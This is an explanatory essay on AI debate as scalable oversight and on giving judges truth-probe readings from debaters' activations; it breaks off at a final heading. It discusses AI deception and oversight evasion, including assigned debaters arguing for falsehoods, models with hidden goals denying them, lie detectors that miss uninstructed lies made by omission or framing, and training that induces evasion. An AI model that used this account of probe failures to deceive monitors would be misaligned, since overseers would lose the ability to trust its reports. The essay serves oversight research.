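# Giving debate judges access to debaters' internal truth-probe readings

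## Debate, assigned sides and truth probes

In AI safety, debate is a proposed method of "scalable oversight", the attempt to give accurate feedback to AI systems whose answers a supervisor cannot verify alone because the systems know more or reason better. Two copies of a language model argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right.

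Debate is usually a black-box method, meaning the judge sees only the debaters' text. White-box methods also use a model's activations, the vectors it computes internally while processing text. One white-box tool is the truth probe, a small classifier that uses activations to separate statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. A judge could read the arguments and also see a truth probe's score next to each claim. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a debate judge, so the case for it has to rest on separate evidence about debate and truth probes.

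### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

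The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither can gain by letting the other's false statement go unchallenged. In a graded variant, the judge gives one agent a score between −1 and 1 and the other gets the negative of it, so if Alice gets 0.5, Bob gets −0.5. The model trains by playing against itself, much as Go programs do, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. After training, a user can stop the game after step 2 and take the answer.

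The running example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali won't work because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose to pursue, which leaves out most of what could be said about Alaska or Bali.

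All of this depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone). They use a counting problem to show how little work a refutation can take. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In the idealised version, with perfect players and a judge who can do only quick computations, debate can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE,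 roughly the problems a computer can solve with modest memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks answers directly can settle only questions in NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, and they regard the claim about lying as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Arguments in ordinary language are harder to split cleanly into parts. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Writeup*, an early account of debates over physics puzzles, that the dishonest debater could often avoid committing to a clear position and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of its case. A judge in such a debate might reasonably want some other sign of which debater is arguing dishonestly.

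### Assigned sides, chosen sides and consultancy

In the 2018 game, the agents choose what to argue for. Irving and colleagues count this as a safety advantage because the rules do not create an adversary whose job is to fool the human. In their main experiment, by contrast, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. Both players saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed it pixel by pixel to a judge that saw nothing else. They reasoned that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. For games between people, they recommended assigning sides at random, because two human debaters might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit.

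Most later experiments kept this assigned-side protocol, in which the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend, regardless of what the debater believes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave human debaters a short story that the judge could not read, and randomly chose which of them would defend the right answer to a question about it. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. A judge who ends at 80% for one answer gives its defender −0.32 and the opponent −2.32. The two scores do not sum to zero, but whatever raises one lowers the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave the same kind of question to two copies of one trained model, with one copy defending the correct answer and the other defending the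 wrong answer that annotators had marked as most tempting. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judge still has to work out which debater is defending the correct answer.

The proposal for probes depends on at least one debater arguing against its own view. Assigning sides ensures this when the debaters are two copies of one model, because the copies share whatever view the model has and must defend different answers.

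Letting debaters choose a side doesn't always free them from defending answers they believe are false. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a format called open debate, in which the protagonist defends the answer the model gives when asked the question directly, and the antagonist is assigned the opposite answer. Since both debaters are the same model, the antagonist always argues against the model's own direct answer. The design in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives debaters more choice. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic decides whether to agree, so neither has to defend a position it believes is false.

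The standard comparison for debate is consultancy, in which a single model or person argues to the judge for one answer, with no opponent. In Michael and colleagues' version, there is a 50% chance that the consultant must defend the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of current training from human feedback, in which a person who cannot tell true answers from false ones rewards whatever sounds true. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would give anyway. Elasky and colleagues prefer that baseline because they think forcing the consultant to argue for an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy look weaker than it is.

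### How a probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of activations per token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 entries. Call one such vector h. A linear probe turns it into a score:

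score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, b is a constant, and σ converts w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. A small example uses two entries instead of 4,096, with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. A statement that produces h = (2, 1) gets σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and one that produces h = (0, 1) gets σ(−1.5), or about 0.18.

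The weights come from labelled examples. Poulis and colleagues ran statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", through the model and recorded the vector at the final token, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that push scores for true statements towards 1 and scores for false ones towards 0. (Poulis and colleagues subtract the average vector μ from h and leave out b, which amounts to setting b = −w·μ.) Training the probe does not change the language model. The vector w is the "truth direction", and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along it. The researchers then test the probe on statements not used in training.

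Deception probes are closely related to truth probes, but they are trained on honest and dishonest responses instead of true and false statements. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a lie detection method as one that classifies whether a statement is a lie for the model in question. Specifying the model matters because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, design their probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them false. By their definition, a knowing falsehood can be true if the model is mistaken.

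Someone has to pick a threshold to turn the probe's scores into verdicts. The detector flags a claim as a lie if it scores below the threshold. Suppose a debater makes ten claims, five that it internally represents as false and five that it represents as true. The probe scores the five lies 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, and the five honest claims 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The detector's true positive rate is the share of lies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest claims it flags.

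| Threshold | Lies flagged | Honest claims flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

A higher threshold catches more lies but also makes more false accusations. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate). It equals the chance that the probe ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest claim. In the example, the probe correctly orders 22 of the 25 pairs of a lie and an honest claim, so its AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank honest claims as more suspicious than lies.

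Even when a lie detector has a good AUROC, someone still has to choose its threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure but acknowledges that a deployed lie detector needs a strict limit on false positives, because too many flags penalise honest behaviour. For example, in one training scheme in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a truthful response that the detector wrongly flags receives the same negative reward as a flagged lie.

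Hollinsworth and colleagues measured probes' error rates on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, when only one of them actually has it. Their strongest probe, a small nonlinear neural network that reads many layers and tokens at once, caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. How useful such a probe is to a judge depends on how common lies are. Among 100 lies and 100 honest claims, a detector with those rates raises 97 flags, and 94 of them are right. But a debater defending a wrong answer may also make many true claims. With 10 lies among 200 claims, the same detector raises about 15 flags, and only around six in ten are right.

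### A reading beside each claim

In its simplest form, the proposal adds one step to an assigned-side debate. After a debater makes a claim, the system running the debate records the debater's activations at the end of that claim, applies the probe, and prints the score next to the text. This score, called the reading, is specific to that claim, context and model. The judge sees the claim with its reading, then the opponent's reply with its own readings, and finally picks an answer as usual. Because both debaters are copies of one model, one probe can serve for both. Other designs might show the judge a flag instead of a number, or readings for only some of the claims.

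Suppose Bob claims that expedited passport service takes two weeks, and the probe reads 0.12 on that claim. If the probe works as intended, the reading is evidence that Bob's model represents the claim as false. It is not direct evidence of how long the service takes, so the judge has to infer the answer from what the model represents.

Experimenters have usually tried to keep such signs from the judge. Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, so they held back each speech until both were ready. That precaution makes sense in a test of argument alone. Designers who give the judge a truth reading, by contrast, are deliberately providing such a sign.

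Researchers have proposed access to debaters' internals since AI debate was first introduced, but earlier proposals gave that access to the opposing debater. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each agent see the other's activations from earlier turns, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, proposed giving the debaters tools for inspecting each other's internals, so that one could win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking in the other. Hubinger also pointed out that the second debater has to defend an answer it does not believe, so a rule against all deception would forbid the debate itself.

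### The case for access in five premises

The argument for showing probe readings to the judge is that a debater assigned to defend a wrong answer may out-argue its opponent while still representing internally that the answer is wrong. The conclusion that showing the readings would improve the debate depends on five premises.

1. A debater arguing for a falsehood still represents it as false. The order to defend a wrong answer changes what the model writes, while the representation that it would have had without the order survives.
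2. A probe can recover that representation in this setting. The probe has to work on an advocate's speech in the middle of a contest, and not only on plain statements like the one about Paris.
3. The reading tells the judge something that the arguments do not. An opponent's rebuttals already expose some false claims, so the readings have to help with questions that the judge would otherwise get wrong.
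4. The judge weighs the reading correctly, giving it as much influence as its error rates justify alongside the arguments.
5. All this survives training the debaters to win. Debate is meant to supply a training signal, and a judge who uses readings makes them part of what the debaters' reward depends on. The other four premises therefore have to hold for debaters that have already had many rounds of such training.

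## What a truth reading could be measuring

Unless the probe tracks the debater's beliefs, a low reading doesn't show that the debater represents its claim as false. The probe may instead track something else that differed between the true and false statements in its training data.

Take Bob again, and say the experimenter told him to argue for Bali. Suppose that expedited passport service really takes six weeks, and Bob says it takes two. His reading could follow any of at least six things:

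- Whether the claim is true. It is false, so the reading is low.
- The model's default belief, which is what it says consistently when someone asks it neutrally and it has no incentive to lie. If it says six weeks, the reading is low.
- The belief of the character the model is playing. If that character is a Bali enthusiast who believes his own case, the reading is high.
- The prescribed answer, which is the one the model's instructions require it to defend. A two-week service supports Bali, so the reading is high.
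- An intention to deceive. If Bob is trying to make the judge believe something he thinks is false, a deception probe flags the claim, which amounts to a low reading.
- What the judge, or a typical person, would accept. Two weeks sounds about right, so the reading is high.

The statements that researchers use to train truth probes rarely separate these possibilities. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and the model, most characters it might play, and almost everyone else would accept it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this is hard to avoid because training requires settled facts with clear labels, and the truth of such facts coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being something most Westerners believe. In earlier work, they examined probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common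 facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

Testing a probe on new statements from the same kind of list does not reveal the problem. The six quantities do diverge when debaters are assigned sides, at least for the debater on the wrong side.

### Knowing falsehoods, default beliefs and lies

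Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the term "knowing falsehood" to avoid having to establish what a model intends. Write C for everything in a transcript before the model's final response, including any reasoning. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for a model M if the response asserts at least one statement s such that

Bel_M(¬s | C)

which means that, given the context C, M believes that s is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a model believes a statement if any one of the following holds:

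1. Contextual evidence. The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that gives it.
2. Neutral elicitation. The context contains some pressure that should push the model to deny the statement. With the smallest change that removes the pressure, and no competing incentive left over, the model affirms the statement with high probability.
3. Training-instilled belief. The model does well on training data that it could not do well on without having absorbed the statement.

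Each of these fits some debates. When only the debaters can read the story under debate, the story is in their context, and that contextual evidence establishes what a debater believes about events the story states plainly. On a question of general knowledge, an experimenter can delete the instruction to argue for Bali and ask the debater again.

Neutral elicitation, however, treats what the model says without the instruction as its belief with the instruction in place. This makes it true by definition that a debater assigned a side keeps its belief, and only separate evidence from the activations can show whether it actually does. *Self-Persuasion*, a set of field experiments at two international debating competitions, found that human debaters randomly assigned a side shifted their factual beliefs towards it, even with incentives to report truthfully.

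The definition also applies to whole responses, so one knowing falsehood among ten claims is enough to mark the entire response. But a judge who sees a reading beside each claim needs a probe that works on individual claims.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, which is the stance its default assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther is therefore lying when it says the Earth is flat, even though the statement suits the character. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user sees the same false content whatever led the model to write it. To establish the default belief, they ask the model each question five times, with the instruction to be a helpful assistant, and discard questions that it gets wrong. This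 is sensible for testing whether a probe recovers knowledge that the model has. But default belief and truth then never differ in their data, so the data cannot show which of the two a successful probe follows.

A lie-detection contest in July 2026 used a similar definition, also based on repeated questioning without pressure to lie. A team from the research group EleutherAI did very well with a text-only method that had a smaller, trusted model answer the question and used its answer as a proxy for what the suspect model knew. This works when the smaller model knows the answer, but in a debate it would mostly tell the judge what the judge already believes.

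The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives four conditions for lying under the traditional philosophical definition. A person must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it is true. The speaker must take the addressee to be a person, which excludes goldfish, dogs and robots. On a strict reading, one language model therefore cannot lie to another, although some philosophers reject this condition and think people can lie to robots.

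### Does an assigned advocate lie?

Suppose the judge knows that the experimenter assigned the sides. Bob believes the service takes six weeks but says it takes two. Whether he is lying depends on how much the judge's knowledge excuses him for saying something he believes is false.

Several accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that Bob is not lying. For Chisholm and Feehan, a speaker asserts something only if he thinks the hearer is justified in taking him to believe it, and a judge who knows that Bob was assigned his position has little justification for thinking he believes it. Carson gives the example of two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, each knowing the other does too. Neither vouches for what he says, so on Carson's first definition neither lies. Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths,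 and a judge who agrees to run such a debate has arguably consented. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, remarks that competitive debaters often defend views they do not hold, and that this does not undermine debate.

On the other side, the traditional definition of lying depends only on what Bob intends, and a debater who wants to win intends the judge to believe him. Whether the judge sees through him doesn't matter. Stokke drops the intention to deceive and says that a speaker lies by proposing something he believes is false as common ground for the conversation, which Bob also does. Applbaum (1998), in *Are Lawyers Liars?*, defends an earlier suggestion that lawyers are "serial liars", since they repeatedly try to make others believe what they themselves think is false. Applbaum thinks that calling this zealous advocacy only redescribes it. False beliefs induced in art or play may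 be harmless because they don't influence anyone's will, but lawyers deceive in order to influence it, and so do debaters.

The comparison with negotiators seems weaker than it first appears. Each negotiator knows the other's stated limit is unreliable, whereas the judge knows only that one of the two debaters is defending the wrong answer, and Bob gains if the judge thinks it is his opponent. The assignment also doesn't cover everything Bob said. The experimenter told him to support Bali, but he came up with the two-week figure himself. Lawyers' rules draw a comparable line. Applbaum notes that lawyers may not offer evidence they know is false, although they may offer evidence they reasonably believe is false. So Bob's support for Bali is fairly easy to excuse as part of the role, but the passport claim is much harder to excuse.

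Both debaters are trying to persuade the judge, so that intention does not distinguish them. The dispute matters for probes mainly because the model might treat debate as a game in which false claims are allowed. A deception probe trained on ordinary lies might then not react to Bob at all. A probe that tracks the model's default belief would not have this problem, because it does not depend on whether the claim counts as a lie.

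### When an internal state counts as a belief

Definitions based on belief don't specify what inside a model would count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree, and the better an internal state meets them, the more useful it is to think of that state as a belief.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about claims the model should be right about. Testing this requires settled claims, which excludes questions such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Unfortunately, people most want debate for hard, unsettled questions.

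Coherence means that the state is roughly consistent with logic and doesn't change when a statement is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent state cannot mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Similarly, if Alice's "six weeks" and Bob's "two weeks" both get high readings in a debate, something is wrong with the probe, whoever is right. But coherence is not enough on its own, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

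Uniformity means that one way of decoding the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If it held, a probe trained on settled facts could be trusted more on disputed ones. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the truth direction can differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

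Use means that the model draws on the state when it produces text. To test this, researchers can edit the activations so that a true statement registers as false, and check whether the model's answers get worse. The test is harder to apply to an advocate. A deceptive model also does better with true beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, but it behaves very differently from an honest one. Bob, for example, might use the six-week figure only to decide which topics to avoid. A debater also has good reason to track what its judge will accept and write accordingly, so evidence of use would not by itself show that a state is a belief.

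### Whose belief a probe would read

Speaking of "the model's belief" also assumes that there is a single believer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe language models as something like authors. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires it. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly talk to this character. Marks and colleagues are comfortable attributing beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but are more cautious about attributing them to the underlying model.

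They illustrate the difference with a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may be mistaken, or may be using the number for some other purpose, such as a coded message. The same question applies to Bob's figure of two weeks. The model may have the right figure and be writing an advocate who misstates it, or it may not have the right figure. A reading of the author's knowledge would distinguish these two cases, but a reading of the character's belief might not.

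An instruction to argue for Bali leaves the character's belief unclear. The character could be a hired advocate who knows the case is weak, and so shares the model's default belief, or an enthusiast who believes the prescribed answer. If a probe tracks the character's belief, rewording the debaters' instructions could change the readings even when the question and the model stay the same.

Marks and colleagues describe several views of how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and are unsure which is right. In the "actor" view, one character can play another, so the Assistant could play the advocate and keep its own opinion throughout. This view suits the proposal best. In the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulator and only the characters it runs have agency. If the advocate is the only character running, it is less clear whose disagreement a low reading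 would show, although the simulator may still need the facts to produce the advocate's arguments. At the other extreme, in the "shoggoth" view, the model itself has alien goals and the Assistant is a mask.

Experimenters can at least separate a character's belief from the truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) have models play historical figures such as Darwin and compare two sets of statements now known to be false. Darwin's contemporaries would have endorsed one set, which includes the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and rejected the other. Because both sets are false, if the role changes the probe's scores more for one set than for the other, that suggests the probe is picking up the character's belief or something close to it. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand, and they acknowledge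 that their probes may follow a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues separate a character's belief from the prescribed answer by describing someone who privately believes a falsehood, without telling the model to voice that belief.

### Hard cases

The table shows what a perfect probe for each quantity would read in five situations. "High" means the claim looks true or honest. In every row, the service really takes six weeks, but the judge finds two weeks more plausible.

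| Debater and claim | Truth | Default belief | Character's belief | Prescribed answer | No intention to deceive | Judge would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues against its view: says two weeks, believes six | Low | Low | Depends on the character | High | Low | High |
| Sincerely wrong: says two weeks and believes it | Low | High | High | High | High | High |
| No view: says two weeks, but gives varying answers when asked neutrally | Low | None to read | Depends on the character | High | Disputed | High |
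| Misleading truth: says the service took two weeks last year, knows it now takes six | High | High | High | High | Low | High |
| Assigned the side it believes: argues for Alaska, says six weeks | High | High | High | High | High | Low |

The sincerely wrong debater is not lying under any of the three definitions, but its opponent, Alice, is a copy of the same model. When she correctly says six weeks, she contradicts the model's default belief. Her true claim therefore qualifies as a knowing falsehood, and an accurate reading of that belief counts against her.

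If a debater has no view on a claim, repeated questioning gives no consistent answer, so there is no default belief to find, but a probe still outputs a number. Under the traditional definition, the debater is not lying when it makes the claim, because it does not believe the claim is false. Carson thinks that not believing the claim is enough for a lie. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing probes on claims about which a model could not have a reasonable belief, like the one about the stars, to see whether the scores are suitably uncertain.

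A misleading truth differs from an honest statement only in the speaker's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and under the traditional definition of lying it is an attempt to deceive but not a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude such statements from what their probes should detect.

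When the debater believes its assigned side, only a probe that follows the judge's expectations makes errors, giving too low a reading to a true claim that sounds unlikely. A probe that follows the prescribed answer gives a high reading in all five rows. It would make both debaters look honest in every debate, so the judge could rely only on the arguments.

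## Ways to show readings to a judge

In the simplest design, the judge sees one score beside each claim, taken from the debater that made the claim. Almost every part of this design can vary, and some changes affect which of the six quantities a reading is likely to track. Most of the evidence on these options comes from lie detection outside debate.

### Positions, claims and omissions

The probe could score a debater's whole position. Such a score is easy to label, because the experimenter knows which debater had to defend the wrong answer. But a low score for Bob's whole case suggests only that the model represents Bali as the wrong answer. It doesn't show where his argument fails, so the judge has nothing to check. A judge who trusts the score also has little reason to read the arguments.

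Scores for individual claims are easier to combine with the arguments. If the two-week figure gets a low score, the judge knows to check it. These scores take more work, though, because a person or another model has to divide each speech into claims, and many sentences in a debate, such as "Bali would suit you better", are hard to call true or false.

Both kinds of score can miss a debater that misleads by leaving things out. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tested a detector on whole responses from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. When the prompt had told the model to deceive, the detector ranked the deceptive response as more suspicious than a truthful response to the same question at least 90% of the time. When the model deceived without being told to, the figure was between 53% and 72%. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged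 only 9% of these uninstructed lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger one. The lies it missed relied on omission, euphemism or selective framing. Debaters are told to win but usually not to lie, so their misleading statements could resemble either the instructed or the uninstructed lies.

### Follow-up questions and the contrast score

The system can ask the debater a question about its speech and score the reply instead of the speech. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) introduced an early version, which asks a model yes-or-no questions such as "Does lying make you feel sad?" after a suspected lie. A classifier then estimates from the pattern of answers whether the model lied.

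Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, train a probe on a model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to whether it has just lied. They first instruct the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and ask it which country a famous city is in. Because the model confesses to some lies and denies others, the probe cannot identify lies from the word "yes" or "no" alone. The question "did you lie?" worked best of the wordings they tried.

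Hollinsworth and colleagues don't let the model choose its answer. After the response, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", a technique known as prefilling. Their probe gives high scores to falsehoods, so it runs in the opposite direction from the truth probe described earlier. The contrast score is

contrast = s(Yes) − s(No)

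where s(Yes) is the probe's score on the reply "Yes." and s(No) is its score on "No." If the response was a lie, "Yes." is a second lie and "No." is an honest admission, so the contrast should be positive. If the response was honest, it should be negative.

The subtraction is meant to remove anything about the context that raises or lowers both scores equally. Suppose an honest response in a calm conversation gives s(Yes) = 0.25 and s(No) = 0.60, and that in a heated debate the probe scores everything 0.20 higher, giving 0.45 and 0.80. The contrast is −0.35 in both cases, although the score on "Yes." alone has nearly doubled.

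In a debate, the system would ask the question in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, so the exchange doesn't affect the next speech. The question would also have to name a claim, because "Did you respond truthfully?" covers everything the debater just said. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared three wordings in tests where AI agents secretly worked on a side task. The wording changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model they tested, but by at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion parameters or more. The most specific wording, which asked about a hidden side task, usually did best.

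They also tested a baseline that needs no probe, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as replies. On eight models trained to hide something, the baseline's median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the neural-network probe described earlier. An experiment with debate judges would need the same baseline, because much of the probe's accuracy may come from the follow-up question.

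Follow-up probes can also fail badly when a model is playing a role. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a version of Cooney and colleagues' probe on Llama 3.3 70B playing characters such as a flat-earther. The AUROC was 0.901 when true answers followed a neutral prompt and false answers followed the character's prompt. It fell to 0.328 when both followed the character's prompt, which is closer to a debate, where a debater's true and false claims follow the same instructions. A uniform shift in the scores could not have caused this drop, because each comparison was between answers given under the same prompt. The ranking had largely reversed, and subtracting one reply's score from the other's is not designed to correct that.

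### Whose activations the probe reads

The system can read the debater's own activations, or it can run the transcript through a frozen copy of the model saved before debate training. Until training begins, both methods produce the same activations because the weights are the same, as long as the copy receives the debater's full context, including its instructions and any private reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning can affect how well probes perform. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' side-task tests, keeping earlier reasoning in the context lowered every probe's AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest Nemotron-3 model, but changed it by less than 0.02 on the largest.

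The two options differ once training changes the debater's weights. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to flag possible lies while labelling a model's training data. They always applied it to the original model's activations, as did *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. As a check, the later study also trained a probe on the finished models' activations, and the measured rates of undetected deception barely changed. But a penalty during training had kept those models close to the original models, and long training on debates might move a model further.

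Training the debater cannot alter a frozen copy that supplies the readings, but the copy also lacks whatever the debater learned in that training. For example, the two models that deny having the same hidden goal share a common ancestor, and only one of them has the goal. If the ancestor processed the two denials in identical transcripts, its activations would be identical, so the probe would give both denials the same score. Only the debater's own activations can reveal a difference in beliefs that came from training.

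A frozen copy may also take on Bob's side if it reads the transcript from his position. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to general yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation, written by a different model, in which two models argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the answers that Gemma represented as factual switched back and forth depending on which side it was playing.

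Presenting the transcript differently might help. Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker changes after science-fiction stories that the conversation clearly presented as fiction. Similarly, a designer could give the frozen copy the debate as a document about two other speakers, instead of giving it the role of one speaker. Lampinen and colleagues did not test whether this kind of framing also weakens the changes after an argument, and a probe calibrated on debaters' own speeches would have to be recalibrated for the new format.

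### A copy with no side to defend

A more drastic way to remove the debater's role is to start a fresh copy of the model that has no side to defend. The system gives the copy a claim from either debater, such as "expedited passport service takes two weeks", asks whether it is true, and applies the probe. The reading then doesn't depend on which debater made the claim.

This comes close to asking the model. If the fresh copy answers honestly, the judge can read "no, about six weeks" without any probe. The evidence so far doesn't favour the more complicated method. When Anthropic compared lie-detection techniques, the best one, prompting a model fine-tuned for honesty to act as the classifier, had an average AUROC of 0.88. Truth probing did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

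Debate researchers have proposed a text-only version called cross-examination. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a debater can, at any point, erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true. The answer then goes back into the main debate. Hubinger describes a related version in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, and the judge sees the answers. That copy still has a side to defend, so its answers are less independent of the debate than those of an opponent whose memory has been erased.

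If the fresh copy is given the debate question itself, the debate may add little. In an open debate, where one debater defends the model's direct answer, the copy would nearly always support that debater. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) makes a related point about how researchers score such experiments. It argues that current models are already quite truthful, so relying on the strong model would give better judge accuracy than any protocol that pairs weak judges with strong models, even though this amounts to no oversight. An experiment that adds neutral readings could therefore report a large improvement that doesn't come from the debate.

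Debate would still be useful in some cases. The neutral copy may be wrong or have no settled view, and the debaters may find evidence that changes the answer. (A copy that reads their arguments before answering is a second judge, as capable as the debaters.) The copy may also know the facts in a dispute without connecting them to the question. The judge could then use neutral readings to check small factual claims, and use the arguments to work out which facts matter. If the model would lie even when asked neutrally, its activations might reveal more than its answer. This is the main reason to probe a neutral copy instead of just asking it, but the probe is also hardest to check in this case, because researchers cannot learn what the model believes by asking it.

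### What the judge and the debaters see

A raw score such as 0.12 has no fixed meaning for a judge until it is calibrated to a probability that the claim is a lie. To do this, the experimenter collects claims that the debater is known to believe or disbelieve, groups them by score, and finds the share of lies in each group. As with flags, what a score implies depends on how common lies are. If a score is six times as common among lies as among honest claims, it implies a 40% chance of a lie when one claim in ten is a lie, but about 86% when half are. A probability calibrated on one mix of claims will therefore mislead judges about a mix with a different share of lies.

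Flags are simpler to read, but they don't show whether a claim is just past the threshold or far beyond it. Whoever sets the threshold also makes an important decision about how many false positives to accept in exchange for more true ones. As Cundy and Gleave raised their detector's false positive rate from zero to 25%, its true positive rate rose from about 35% to 99.8%.

The designer also has to decide whether the debaters see the readings. If Alice sees a low reading on Bob's passport claim, she can use her next speech to challenge it, which is similar to earlier proposals that gave opponents access to each other's internals. If Bob sees it too, he can point out a false alarm, but he could also persuade the judge to ignore a correct one. The system should take readings only once a speech is final, so that he can't keep rewording a claim until it gets a better reading.

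Developers also have to choose whether judges see the readings only when answering users' questions, or also when their verdicts are used to reward debaters in training. Elasky and colleagues study debate as a source of correctness signals for training stronger models, where anything the judge sees can influence the debaters' reward. Cundy and Gleave point out that even giving human labellers a probe-based "deception alarm" is equivalent to their own scheme of training with a lie detector. To keep the readings from influencing the reward, developers could train debaters on the verdicts of judges who saw only the arguments, and add the readings after training. They would lose any accuracy the readings might have added to the training signal.

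### What a working system would need

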